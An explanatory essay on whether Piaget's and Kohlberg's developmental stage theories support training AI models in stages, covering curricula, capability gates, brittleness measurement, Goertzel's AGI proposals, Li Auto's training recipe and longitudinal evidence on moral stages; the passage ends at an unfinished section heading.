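# Developmental stage theories as a justification for training AI in stages

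## What stage theories and staged training each claim

According to a developmental stage theory, the mind changes in kind several times, in a fixed order, as a person grows up. The best-known stage theories are those of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who described stages in children's reasoning about number, quantity and space, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began extending Piaget's approach to moral judgement in the 1950s. Psychologists who doubt that there are stages tend to see development as continuous. In their view, a nine-year-old knows more than a five-year-old and makes fewer mistakes, but thinks in much the same way.

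Some AI researchers draw on stage theories to propose that an AI system should acquire its abilities or values in a set order because children do. Piaget and Kohlberg used "stage" for something that happens in the learner, but in these proposals it means something a trainer does to the learner. Whether facts about stages in children support any decision about training therefore depends on what the stage theorists and the AI researchers each claim.

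### Piaget's four stages

In most textbooks, the sensorimotor stage runs from birth to about age two. The infant acts intelligently but cannot yet represent things that are out of sight. New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development*, a page of extracts from Piaget, describes a baby of four or five months reaching for a dangling watch. When Piaget drops a napkin over it, the baby withdraws the hand as if the watch had ceased to exist. Infants begin to search under the napkin only towards the end of their first year. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, the child can let a word, a picture or a toy stand for something else, but cannot yet mentally reverse an action. In the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven or twelve, the child can reason logically about actual objects. In the formal operational stage, from about twelve, the adolescent can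 work out what would follow if a hypothesis were true.

People usually remember the step from preoperational to concrete thought because of the pouring task. In the familiar version, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one and asks whether there is still the same amount. Piaget also used beads. The child puts blue beads into one container and red beads into another, one of each at a time, so the numbers match, then pours the red beads into a taller, thinner container. Until about six and a half, children think the number has changed, which is a more striking mistake than with water because beads can't swell or shrink. Some think there are more beads because the column is higher, others that there are fewer because it is thinner. When Piaget asked where the extra beads had come from, the question only surprised them.

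At about seven, children change both their answers and their reasons. They now point out that nobody has added or removed a bead, that one could pour the beads back, or that the new container's extra height makes up for its smaller width. Piaget maintained that children give these same three arguments whatever the experimental problem. This claim matters because it would suggest a general change in how children think, which is of more interest than a discovery about beads.

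The number of stages in Piaget's theory is less settled than it appears in textbooks. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment*, traces how it changed over his career. In the 1920s Piaget had three stages, beginning with one called autism (in an old sense of the word, for undirected thinking), but he gave up that scheme by 1936 after closely observing his own children. His later works mostly use three stages or four (the three-stage version has no separate preoperational stage), but five and six also occur, and he sometimes mixed schemes within one book. This variation need not refute the theory, because the stages that the later schemes share keep the same order, and one might divide a real sequence more or less finely. Still, Piaget insisted that the stages were natural divisions in development, not just a convenience for the investigator, and natural divisions should not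 vary from book to book. An engineer who wanted to copy "Piaget's sequence" would also have to choose among these versions.

### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg told people stories about moral conflicts and asked what the character should do and why. In the most famous story, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can borrow only half the money and the druggist refuses to wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. In his 1971 conference paper *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg used people's answers to such stories to distinguish three levels of moral thinking, each with two stages.

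| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | Why one keeps the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Punishment and obedience | Those in power permit it and do not punish it | To avoid punishment |
| | 2. Exchange | It serves one's own needs, or trades one favour for another | To get rewards and favours |
| Conventional | 3. Good relations | It pleases or helps other people | To avoid their disapproval |
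| | 4. Law and order | It does one's duty and upholds the social order | To avoid censure by authorities, and guilt |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract | It respects individual rights and standards on which the whole society agrees | To keep the respect of an impartial observer |
| | 6. Universal principles | It follows principles of justice that hold for everyone | To avoid condemning oneself |

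Kohlberg scored people's reasoning about Heinz and disregarded whether they approved of the theft, because people at different stages can reach the same verdict. Crain (1985) compares two typical answers in the textbook chapter *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*. A child at stage 1 says that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law and, when asked for more, can add only that thieves go to jail. Someone at stage 4 also says that Heinz was wrong, often with sympathy for his motives, but explains that society would fall into chaos if everyone broke the law for a good reason. A child may also approve of the theft and still be at stage 1, for instance by reasoning that Heinz took nothing big and so won't get into trouble.

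Kohlberg also followed individuals as they grew. At thirteen, a boy he called Tommy considered whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in great pain who asked to die. Tommy thought her husband would not like it, since a new wife is "not really the same". He was treating her as something useful that is hard to replace (stage 2). At sixteen, he answered the same question by saying that no pet could mean as much to a family as a human being does (stage 3). By the time of Crain's chapter, Kohlberg had stopped scoring anyone at stage 6, the highest stage, partly because researchers were not finding people who reasoned at that level consistently.

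### What makes something a stage

Crain lists five conditions that Piaget set for true mental stages. Kohlberg tried to show that his own stages met them. Many processes have phases that do not meet all five conditions.

Each stage must differ qualitatively from the next. Children at Kohlberg's stages 1 and 2 both talk about punishment, for example, but at stage 1 they take it as proof that the act was wrong, while at stage 2 they see it only as a risk that it is sensible to avoid. Each stage must also be a structured whole, meaning that its abilities rest on a single underlying structure and so should appear together across many tasks. Kohlberg interpreted this condition loosely and reported that about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage, whatever the dilemma. Piaget acknowledged systematic delays between tasks that should need the same mental structure, and coined the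 term *décalage* for them.

Writers on AI most need the third condition, invariant sequence, which means that everyone goes through the stages in the same order, at whatever speed, without skipping or reversing. Piaget illustrated this with geometry. Children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean ideas, such as length and angle, much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but Piaget would speak of a stage only if children everywhere grasped those ideas after topological ones, such as whether a figure is open or closed. As Winstanley explains the theory, circumstances can speed up or slow a child's progress, but the child cannot skip a stage, since each is needed for those that follow. Kohlberg said much the same of moral stages and added that a person may stop permanently at any of them.

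The fourth condition, integration, means that a later stage keeps what the earlier ones achieved and fits it into a broader way of reasoning. Someone at stage 4 still understands the appeal to Heinz's good intentions but gives it less weight than the need for law. The last condition, universality, means that the others hold in every culture. Kohlberg claimed that even when cultures teach different moral beliefs, the forms of reasoning behind those beliefs are the same and come in the same order.

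Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, uses a slightly different list, which Piaget put forward in 1960. It shares sequence, structure and integration with Crain's, but adds two items about how change happens: each stage completes the work of the last and prepares the next, and growth proceeds as the child's ideas fall out of balance and settle into a new balance. Brainerd thought the theory depended mainly on sequence and structure. Brainerd's larger complaint was that even a correct description of stages may explain nothing. If a mother asks why her baby sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the "oral stage", she has learned only that he sucks his thumb, unless someone can detect the stage by other means. A developer who said that a model failed because it had not yet reached the right stage would likewise explain nothing without another way to detect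 the stage.

### Stages and prerequisites

Even if investigators found an order that held for every child in every country, that would not prove that development happens in stages. Brainerd showed why with an example from primary school.

A prerequisite is a skill that forms part of another skill, so nobody can perform the second without the first. For example, the usual way to work out 23 × 14 is to multiply 23 by 4 to get 92, multiply 23 by 10 to get 230, and add the results to get 322. A child who cannot add cannot do the last step. If we test many children on addition and on multiplication of this kind, we should therefore expect to find some who can do neither, some who can only add, and some who can do both. We should never find one who can multiply but not add, and if we seemed to, the sensible conclusion would be that one of the tests was faulty. Brainerd calls such an order a "measurement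 sequence" because the content of the tests guarantees it. The order does not depend on a timetable in the brain or a general change in the child's thinking.

So a prerequisite can fix an order without there being any stage. A stage is also supposed to govern many tasks at once, whereas a prerequisite links only particular skills. Addition comes before long multiplication, but we can't infer from that order whether the same child can take another person's point of view. Brainerd thought that many of Piaget's sequences are prerequisites of this kind, though he did not say that all of them are. For example, children must be able to match two sets of objects one to one before they can understand that the sets still match when someone spreads one of them out.

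This point seems to need two qualifications when applied to machines. First, whether one skill is a prerequisite for another depends on the method used. A pupil who has memorised the times table can recite that six sevens are forty-two without adding anything, so long multiplication is the better example. Even there, a neural network might conceivably find the product without a separate addition step. The second qualification concerns values. It is hard to imagine long multiplication without addition, but easy to imagine someone who respects the law without ever having cared much about being liked. Kohlberg's order is therefore a bolder claim than the arithmetical one and needs more evidence.

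### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a piece of text into a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers usually train it in several phases.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example responses that it should imitate. In many recipes, the next stage is preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked. The common method,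 direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as the baseline. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Alignment training is the part of this process that aims at the intended values and conduct, and most of it happens after pretraining.

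Piaget's theory isn't needed to explain this sequence. Raw text is plentiful, good example responses are expensive, and a model must be able to write a coherent response before anyone can usefully compare two of them. The training also differs from integration in Kohlberg's sense, because each phase ordinarily adjusts the same weights, or weights that act together with them, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the model will keep what it learned earlier. Researchers use the term "forgetting" for the loss of earlier learned behaviour through training on something else.

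### Three kinds of staging

People who recommend training AI "in stages" may mean any of three things. The first is a curriculum, a planned order of training data or tasks, typically from easy to hard, such as one-digit sums before three-digit sums. The model eventually sees all the material, so the natural comparison is with a model trained on the same material in random order. A curriculum is worth having as long as the order makes some difference to what the model learns or how fast it learns.

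With a capability gate, developers hold some abilities back until the model passes a test. For example, they might not train a model to operate computers on its own until it has shown that it reports its mistakes honestly. The purpose is generally caution, and a model that keeps failing may never get the further training. Using a gate means assuming something close to the structured whole, namely that success on the test indicates how the model will behave on a great many other tasks.

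A staged alignment recipe is a fixed sequence of training phases meant to give a model the intended values and conduct. For example, a developer might train a model to obey simple rules, then to give the reasons behind them, and then to handle cases where they conflict. This is the closest of the three to Kohlberg's theory, and it has the heaviest burden of proof because its advocates must claim that teaching the same lessons in another order would produce worse or less durable values. Showing that children always pass through stages in the same order would not establish this. If learners followed that order however they were taught, a trainer would not need to impose it.

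### Measuring brittleness

The usual argument for staged training is that it produces durable behaviour, so we need a way to measure brittleness, the tendency of trained behaviour to fail after a modest change in context, wording, model or later training. Let *p* be the share of test cases in which the model behaves as intended under the original conditions, and *q* the share after one specified change. Brittleness under that change is *p* − *q*. The change must not alter the right answer. For example, a model is not brittle if it stops refusing a request because the new wording has made the request harmless.

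In an invented example, a model trained in stages refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with fraud, but only 60 when the same requests are presented as scenes for a novel. Its brittleness under that change is 35 percentage points. A second copy of the model, trained on the same examples in shuffled order, refuses 90 of the plain requests and 80 of the fictional ones, a loss of 10 points. The staged model does better on the plain requests at the end of training but is more brittle. For later training, *q* comes from repeating the test after the model has learned something unrelated. For a change of model, it comes from applying the same recipe to a different network. A recipe may do well under one change and badly under another, so a brittleness figure is of little use unless the report also names the change.

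## The reasons given for training AI in stages

In 1950, before any machine could usefully be trained, the British mathematician Alan Turing compared training a machine to raising a child. He suggested that instead of starting with a program that simulates an adult mind, programmers could "try to produce one which simulates the child's" and then give it a suitable education that would turn it into an adult's (quoted in Johnston, 2023, *The Construction of Reality in an AI*).

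Turing suggested starting with a simple learner and teaching it, but he set no stages or order for the lessons. The idea that a machine should learn in the order a child does came from researchers who had read Piaget, and they have meant several different things by it.

### Programs modelled on Piaget's children

Rosenberg's *Piaget and Artificial Intelligence* (1980) urged AI researchers to take Piaget as their guide to what intelligence is and how it grows. Rosenberg noted that learning programs often started with more advanced knowledge than they went on to acquire. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, for example, used fairly sophisticated debugging techniques to learn something that children pick up by the age of two. Piaget had at least tried to explain all intellectual growth from very simple beginnings.

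Rosenberg's main example was a study of children balancing blocks. The youngest press down on the block to keep it in place. Older children notice that most blocks balance at the middle, and they become so attached to this rule that they dismiss exceptions as chance. As they meet more exceptions, they form another rule for those blocks, which takes account of where the weight lies, and they eventually combine the two rules. Rosenberg based a program's steps on this sequence. The program should try things more or less at random, look for a regularity, generalise it too far, collect the exceptions, form a separate theory to cover them, merge the theories, and then look for cases that would refute the result.

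A learner would repeat these steps with each new problem, so they are not stages in the strict sense, because a strict stage governs many tasks at once. Rosenberg introduced the recipe with the words "If Piaget is correct", but an engineer could drop that condition. A program that learned well by overgeneralising and then repairing its theories would be a good program even if children learned differently.

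About ten years later the AI researcher Gary Drescher built a program around Piaget's account of infancy. As Johnston describes it, the program stores what it learns in small units, each with a context, an action and a result. For example, the hand is visible in one place (context), it moves back (action), and it is now visible somewhere else (result). The program then links these units into chains and combines them into more complex knowledge. Drescher concentrated on the first five subdivisions of the sensorimotor stage, assuming that the same mechanism would work for all later development. In this design, the trainer doesn't schedule the stages. If stages appear, it is because a single way of learning produces them once it has enough experience.

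Lee, Meng and Chao imposed a timetable in 2007. They worked in developmental robotics, where researchers try to have robots acquire skills roughly as infants do. According to Johnston, their robot begins under tight constraints on its actions and keeps acting within them until it finds nothing new to do. The constraints then loosen and learning resumes at the next level. They suggested starting with gross limb movements, followed by the sense of where the limbs are, then touch, hearing and sight, and finally fine movements.

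Their method resembles a capability gate, but it loosens the constraints when learning stalls, which can happen even if the learner has mastered nothing. A staged alignment recipe that worked this way could move a model on from honesty training while it still lied in a fifth of cases, as long as that rate had stopped falling.

Johnston writes that staging essentially means that a learner builds new skills on the ones it already has. Few people would dispute this, but it describes prerequisites, which people can recognize without Piaget's theory. For example, a robot must be able to move its arm before it can pick up a cup.

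### Goertzel's ladder

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, made Piaget's stages part of a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle all the intellectual tasks that people can. *Stages of Cognitive Development in Uncertain-Logic-Based AI Systems* (Goertzel and Bugaj, 2006) proposed four stages for such systems: infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. The first three names loosely follow Piaget's, and the added reflexive stage concerns a system's understanding of itself.

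Goertzel and Bugaj defined each stage both by the tasks a system could perform and by how it controlled its own reasoning. Brainerd had complained that a stage explains nothing unless one can detect it independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. The second criterion partly answers him, because researchers could, in principle, inspect how the program controlled its reasoning. But they could do so because Novamente's system used explicit probabilistic logic. A neural network has no labelled component for controlling inference, so someone who says that a language model is "at the concrete stage" will usually be judging by its answers.

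Goertzel (2007) gave practical advice based on the scheme in a talk about the Novamente system, which he placed at the infantile stage. He thought it important to work through the stages methodically and "to be sure the system has really mastered each stage" before going further. He also thought that, with a bit more funding, a working artificial infant was about a year away. He granted that many details of Piaget's theory needed updating, but he kept the general framework.

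This advice depends on some of the disputed details. It assumes that mastering a stage is more than mastering a collection of tasks. If abilities that supposedly belong to the same stage develop years apart, as in Piaget's own *décalages*, a trainer who tests only one of them will move the system on too early. Testing all of them would mean relying on a long list of tests rather than on stages.

### Ethical lessons in order

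Bugaj and Goertzel applied the same thinking to values in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, which compares teaching ethics to an AGI with teaching it to a child, though with graver consequences if the teaching fails. Under one of their five imperatives, nobody should expect a system to act on an ethical principle until it has met many examples of that principle in practice, either in its own experience or by watching others. They argued that a system needs old cases to judge a new one by analogy, and that a system that reasons by logic also needs them to limit the number of inferences it considers.

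In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommended nine ways to improve the odds that an advanced AGI would act for human benefit, which they did not think anyone could guarantee. One was to teach it ethics in a way that respects developmental stages. They argued that lessons on the abstract nature of justice would do little for a system that had not yet learned to share with its peers. Such a system would hold the principle as a bare statement and have trouble connecting it with its habits or its memories of particular situations. A system that already knew fairness from everyday life, and had applied abstract principles to other matters, could use the same lesson. They planned to try this with computer game characters controlled by their OpenCog software. Human players would reward or reproach the characters and explain why.

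The stages themselves come from a scheme by Goertzel and Bugaj. It combines the ideas of Piaget and Kohlberg with those of the psychologists Carol Gilligan, who emphasised empathy and personal relationships, and William Perry, who studied how people's attitudes to knowledge change.

| Ethical stage | Kind of thinking it requires | Typical conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | No consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings, and only erratic empathy |
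| Conventional | Concrete | Follows the Golden Rule as custom interprets it, and has an intuitive idea of fairness and of law and order |
| Mature | Formal | Works principles into a coherent system, and uses reason to extend empathy or hold it in check |
| Enlightened | Reflexive | Gives up moral certainty, judges case by case, and feels compassion for all sentient beings |

A developer might hesitate to train an AI to the highest stage, even though we may admire people who reach it. An enlightened agent is open to revising its deepest ethical beliefs and uses its own judgement about when to practise civil disobedience, yet Goertzel and Pitt also recommend giving an AGI relatively stable top-level goals. The two recommendations may be compatible, since they want the system to keep improving its understanding of those goals. Still, a developer can't learn from child psychology how far a machine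 should progress through the stages. The scheme also allows for relapses, which a strictly invariant sequence would not, because enlightened agents know that they cannot always live up to their stage and watch themselves for regression.

Goertzel and Pitt advised designers to depart from the human model in motivation and build systems with explicit goals arranged in a hierarchy. People take up goals and drop them, pursue several that conflict, and often abuse power when nobody is supervising them. They also thought human empathy comes partly from an infant's physical contact with its parents and from our ability to breathe in time with those around us. A robot or chat program has no such history, so a human goal system copied into it might behave quite unpredictably.

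This seems sensible, but it creates a difficulty for their advice on stages. If human moral growth depends on a body and a family, its order may depend on them too. They could reply that the order of lessons about justice depends only on the lessons' content, since nobody can apply a principle without recognising the cases that fall under it. That is a good reply, and it makes the early lessons prerequisites for the later ones, so the advice would be unaffected if Kohlberg were wrong about children. They also remark elsewhere in the paper that equally intelligent people differ in their ethics partly because they built their beliefs from experiences in a different order. If so, order matters a great deal but varies from person to person.

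Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, responded to Goertzel and Pitt by questioning the usual material for such lessons. Kohlberg's interviews, like many university courses, present a forced choice and discourage people from escaping it. Cox describes a Harvard class on whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to supply organs for four dying ones. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. The lecturer found this interesting but said it spoiled the example. Cox thinks we should want exactly this kind of answer from someone with power. The same concern applies to any training recipe that uses stories like Heinz's, because a model that learns to give higher-stage justifications for Heinz's theft may get better at justifying hard choices without getting better at avoiding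 them.

### The toddler and the language model

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, wanted machines to follow a child's path much further than existing robots, which had mostly stopped at about the level of a toddler who does not yet speak fluently. In one of their examples, a robot arm by Juett and Kuipers starts with two programmed reflexes, flailing and closing its hand on whatever touches it, and from these learns to reach for things and grasp them. Before children walk, they learn to recognise objects, push themselves up, sit, crawl and stand. Stefik and Price sketched a similar path for the mind, from handling objects and planning several steps ahead, through curiosity, imitation and play, to language and reading.

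Yet Stefik and Price also stress that babies acquire several competences at once. They credit babies' success to a "simultaneous multipronged" approach, in which seeing, moving and understanding other people improve together, and language helps with the rest while the child is still learning it. The example of children could therefore support teaching an AI a mixture of lessons as easily as teaching it in sequence.

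Stefik and Price compared the language models of 2023 to "pedantic children who have book knowledge but lack real experience", and expected such models to remain confined to narrow applications. Language models have since become useful in a very wide range of work, including research mathematics, without first learning physical skills such as stacking blocks. This is strong evidence against the view that every capable mind must begin with a sensorimotor stage. Models that learned in a child's order might still make fewer of the strange mistakes that worried Stefik and Price.

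### One developer's reasons

Developers of large models do sometimes mention children. *MindGPT-4ov* (MindGPT-4o Team, 2025) describes how the Chinese carmaker Li Auto trained a model that handles images and text. During supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns specialist knowledge about fields such as cars, healthcare and industry, then recovers general abilities that it lost in the process, and finally learns to respond in the ways users prefer. The team says this order "mirrors human cognitive development", which it describes as moving from understanding the world to strengthening weak areas and then to combining skills.

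Li Auto's training only slightly resembles child development. Children do not start with specialist subjects such as industrial equipment and then relearn how to count. Unlike a child starting out, the model already had general abilities, which the specialist training damaged. In Piaget's theory, each stage preserves what the earlier ones achieved, whereas Li Auto's team expects the first step to damage the model's abilities and plans a later step to restore them.

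The team's other reasons don't concern children and are more convincing. A model tends to make things up when it reasons about a field it has no knowledge of, so it is plausible that knowledge should come before reasoning. Expert labelling is expensive and specialist images are scarce, so the team scores each image for how much information it contains and generates more questions from the richer ones. The team also sorts the training examples by whether the model has mastered them, partly mastered them or not mastered them, and trains less on those the model already handles well.

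Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning, and the order of its stages depends on what a computer can check. The team starts with problems in logic, mathematics and science that have a definite answer, and instructs the model to put its final answer in a marked place so that a program can find and score it. Training on human preferences, by DPO, comes afterwards because there is no answer key for a polite or well-judged reply.

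The arithmetic of reinforcement learning supplies another reason to match problems to the model's current ability. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the group. In the simplest version, attempt *i* has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the group's average. Suppose that three of eight attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.375, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore removes such problems from this phase. It moves some of those that the model always fails back into fine-tuning, where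 the model can learn from example answers. Many teachers would also advise setting work that is neither too easy nor too hard, but in this case the advice follows from a subtraction.

Forgetting is a reason both to divide training into phases and to merge them. A developer who trains a model on one subject after another can give each its own data, scoring and stopping point, but the model may forget the earlier subjects. Merging everything into a single phase keeps all the skills in practice, but the developer must then find proportions in which they do not crowd one another out. Li Auto's team blames random mixing for this kind of imbalance. It compromises by keeping the phases separate but carrying some logic problems from fine-tuning into reinforcement learning, and it adds problems without images so that the model does not get worse at pure text. Experiments can show which arrangement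 causes the least forgetting, and Piaget's theory has no bearing on the question.

The finished model outscored Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a comparable open model, by an average of 3.4% on general questions about images and 3.6% on mathematics and science. We can't attribute these gains to the order of training, because Li Auto's team also changed the data and the rewards.

One company's account cannot show how common any of these reasons is among developers. A larger collection of papers would not help much if it came from a search for mentions of child development, because the search would exclude papers that don't mention it. Published reasons are also an imperfect guide to why a team did something. Engineers may choose an order because it worked in a trial run, and only think of the comparison with children when writing the paper.

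### Decoration, hypotheses and evidence

Writers who compare AI with children rely on stage theory to very different degrees. Often the comparison is decorative, meaning that the recommendation would have as much support without it. Bugaj and Goertzel warn that attempts to hold an AGI back could produce the equivalent of "a bratty or malicious teenager", but they support the warning with the history of slavery, not with research on adolescents. The sentence about cognitive development in *MindGPT-4ov* also seems decorative, since Li Auto's recipe would lose almost no support without it.

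Research on children is sometimes a source of hypotheses about training. Rosenberg's recipe for learning from exceptions and the robot whose constraints loosen when learning stalls are clear examples. More recent and informal proposals include having a language model read about physical objects and simple rights and wrongs before complicated moral choices, or ancient literature before modern. Whether a theory of childhood is true doesn't determine whether the training method it suggests will work, so we have to test the method by training a network.

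The comparison with children serves as evidence when a writer uses facts about children to make us more confident that a training order will work, before anyone has tried it or in conditions where nobody can. This is the only use of the comparison that requires stage theory to be true. Goertzel's advice to master each stage comes close to it. So does Goertzel and Pitt's advice on ethical teaching, though they also make a separate argument about connecting principles with experience.

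Theories of child development are worth considering even though experiments on networks are better evidence, because the experiment one would most like to run on values may be impossible. A developer wants to know whether a model will keep its values when it is much more capable, or in a situation that no tester has thought of. Evidence from children could help, but the argument would have to show that children who acquired their morals in a certain order kept them under pressure, and give good reasons to think that networks resemble children in this respect.

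### The argument that needs stage theory

Spelled out, the argument for using children as evidence has five premises:

1. Abilities that belong to the same stage rest on a single structure and appear together.
2. Children everywhere go through the stages in the same order.
3. No child can skip a stage.
4. Neural networks learn under the same constraint.
5. A network that learns in this order ends up with sturdier abilities or values than one that learns the same material in another order.

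The conclusion is that developers should train AI in this order. Goertzel and Pitt do not set out their case this way, but anyone who relies on Piaget or Kohlberg as evidence for aligning AI in stages needs a similar argument. Different kinds of research bear on different premises.

| Premise | What goes wrong without it | Research that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities appear together | Passing a test of one ability would not show that the learner had completed the stage | Experiments that change the task a child is given |
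| The order is universal | The order might come from schooling or culture | Studies that follow people for years, and studies across cultures |
| Nobody skips a stage | A teacher could go straight to the later lessons | Attempts to teach children ahead of their stage |
| Networks share the constraint | Facts about children would say nothing about machines | Experiments on the order of training data, and observations of what networks learn first when nobody plans the order |
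| The order makes the result sturdier | Developers would have no reason to take the trouble | Alignment training that gives the same lessons in different orders and then measures brittleness |

The premise about networks requires the largest inference, because children and language models learn so differently. A child has a body and a growing brain, and learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. Nursery rhymes and legal judgments typically appear in the same week of the model's training. Researchers including Jeffrey Elman, in the early 1990s, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in 2009, have tested directly whether networks benefit from an easy start. If such experiments give a clear answer, the evidence on children becomes largely unnecessary for questions about training order.

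The premise about sturdiness does not follow from the other four. If a network could not skip a stage, shuffled data would do it no lasting harm, because early exposure to the advanced lessons would only waste computing time. That is a reason to order the data, but only for efficiency.

To reach a conclusion about sturdiness, the advocate must replace the claim that nobody can skip a stage with the weaker claim that a learner can take in later lessons early, but understands them badly and loses them easily. Goertzel and Pitt's example of justice fits this version. Their system can state the abstract principle before it has learned to share, but can't do much else with it. This idea is more promising than strict invariance, and less Piagetian. It also changes what we should look for in research on children. Whether training can get a five-year-old to pass a seven-year-old's test matters less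 than whether the child still passes some months later, on a task that looks different.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who thought each was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all of them are true at about 33%. Staged training might still work if the argument fails, for any of the reasons Li Auto's team gives or for some reason nobody has thought of. But it would then have no support from Piaget or Kohlberg, and a developer would have to judge it by its results.

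## Long-term and cross-cultural studies of the order of development

Researchers have to follow the same people for years to find out whether everyone develops in the same order. Cross-sectional studies, in which researchers interview children of several ages at about the same time, are much quicker, and most of the early evidence for Kohlberg's stages came from them. If most ten-year-olds reason at stage 2 and most sixteen-year-olds at stage 3, that supports the theory, but only weakly, because researchers don't know how those sixteen-year-olds reasoned when they were ten. Some may have skipped stage 2 or slipped back from stage 4.

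In a longitudinal study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, so they have a chance of seeing skips and reversals. Kohlberg expected neither.

### The students who went backwards

Kohlberg and Kramer published the first large longitudinal study of moral reasoning in 1969, and Constance Holstein published the second in 1976. According to Crain, both studies began with teenagers and tested them every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up by one, but a few appeared to have skipped a stage and some had moved down. Holstein, who included girls and also interviewed the teenagers' parents, found that the order held better between Kohlberg's three broad levels than between individual stages. The backward moves in her study were mainly by people at the higher stages.

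In Kohlberg and Kramer's study, the backward moves clustered at college age, with about a fifth of the middle-class participants scoring lower in their second or third year of college than at the end of high school. In *An Analysis of Kohlberg's "Stage 4 ½" within an Enhanced Framework*, Minnameier (2001) reproduces one of the puzzling answers. Roger, aged twenty, thought that Heinz should steal the drug and called him a victim of circumstances. He said that other people could judge Heinz only by their own values, which produced "subjective decisions which are neither permanent nor absolute", and that the same was true of the druggist. This sounds a little like stage 2, where everyone has a viewpoint and looks after his own interests, but few ten-year-olds would express it as Roger did.

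Kohlberg at first accepted that such students had regressed under the strains of late adolescence. By 1973 he had decided that they were moving from stage 4 to stage 5, a transition he called "stage 4½". He thought they had seen that their society's rules were not absolute but had not yet found principles to replace them.

Minnameier points out that this explanation conflicts with Kohlberg's theory, in which people leap from one stage to the next with nothing in between. If there can be a stage 4½, there can also be a stage 4¼, which would strongly support the view that development is continuous. It would also be strange to catch so many students in the middle of a transition, and for those students to be so sure of their opinions. Minnameier instead treats stage 4½ as a full stage in a new scheme of 27 stages. This may describe Roger better, but with 27 stages to choose from, a researcher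 can find a step forward in many changes that would look like retreats on a scale of six.

### Twenty years of interviews

Kohlberg also changed his scoring, which helped the theory more than stage 4½ had. He already thought scoring under his 1958 manual depended too much on what people concluded and too little on how they reasoned. He and his co-workers wrote a more exact manual by studying the interviews of seven boys from his original Chicago sample, then used it to score 51 others. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the results in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). The 58 boys were 10, 13 or 16 years old at the first interview, and the researchers interviewed them again every three or four years for about twenty years.

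Under the new manual, none of the 51 boys skipped a stage, and three (about 6%) showed signs of moving backwards. Crain mentions four other longitudinal studies with similar results, though two of them found somewhat more regression, up to 15%.

The changes with age also look like a sequence. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* plots the share of boys at each stage. Stages 1 and 2 decline sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rises and then falls, and stage 4 grows steadily into adulthood. Many boys seem to have used stage 3 for some years and then left it behind. If stages 3 and 4 were simply two styles of moral thinking that suited different people, we would expect both to rise and then level off.

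This is good evidence for the early and middle parts of Kohlberg's order, and stronger than critics of stage theories sometimes acknowledge. Each boy could have departed from the order several times over the twenty years, but very few did.

### Changing the manual after seeing the results

The 1983 results that confirmed Kohlberg's theory came from the same group of boys as the anomalies of 1969. Between those dates, he changed the definitions of the stages, partly because the boys had not behaved as the theory predicted. The evidence would be stronger if he had written the scoring manual before seeing the anomalies.

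The weight of a result depends on how much likelier it is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose that a nearly perfect sequence has a 90% chance of appearing if the stages are real and, with a manual fixed in advance, a 10% chance if they are not. The result then favours the theory by 9 to 1, and someone who started at even odds should end up 90% confident. If researchers have instead revised the manual until the known anomalies go away, a nearly perfect sequence is easier to obtain even if the theory is false, and its chance might rise to 40%. The ratio then falls to 2.25 to 1, and the same person should be only 69% confident. I have invented these figures, but any revision aimed at removing anomalies lowers the ratio.

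Kohlberg's team built the new manual on seven boys and tested it on the other 51, so they could not simply have fitted it to the answers they went on to score. But they already knew what kind of anomaly the larger group had produced, and the new manual made that kind harder to find. Stage 4 was dominant by age sixteen under the old manual. The new one requires clearer evidence of the higher stages, and stage 4 does not become dominant under it until the twenties and thirties, so a student scored at stage 3 in high school cannot fall from stage 4 in college.

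The revision may well have corrected a mistake. Perhaps some of the schoolboys had only repeated adults' phrases about law and order and had never reasoned at stage 4. But they may also have lost an ability they once had, and the new manual may have hidden that loss. The best way to decide is to apply the finished manual to people who were not involved in its development, so the four other longitudinal studies are especially important. They mostly support the sequence, with somewhat more backward movement than in Chicago.

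### How error can look like regression

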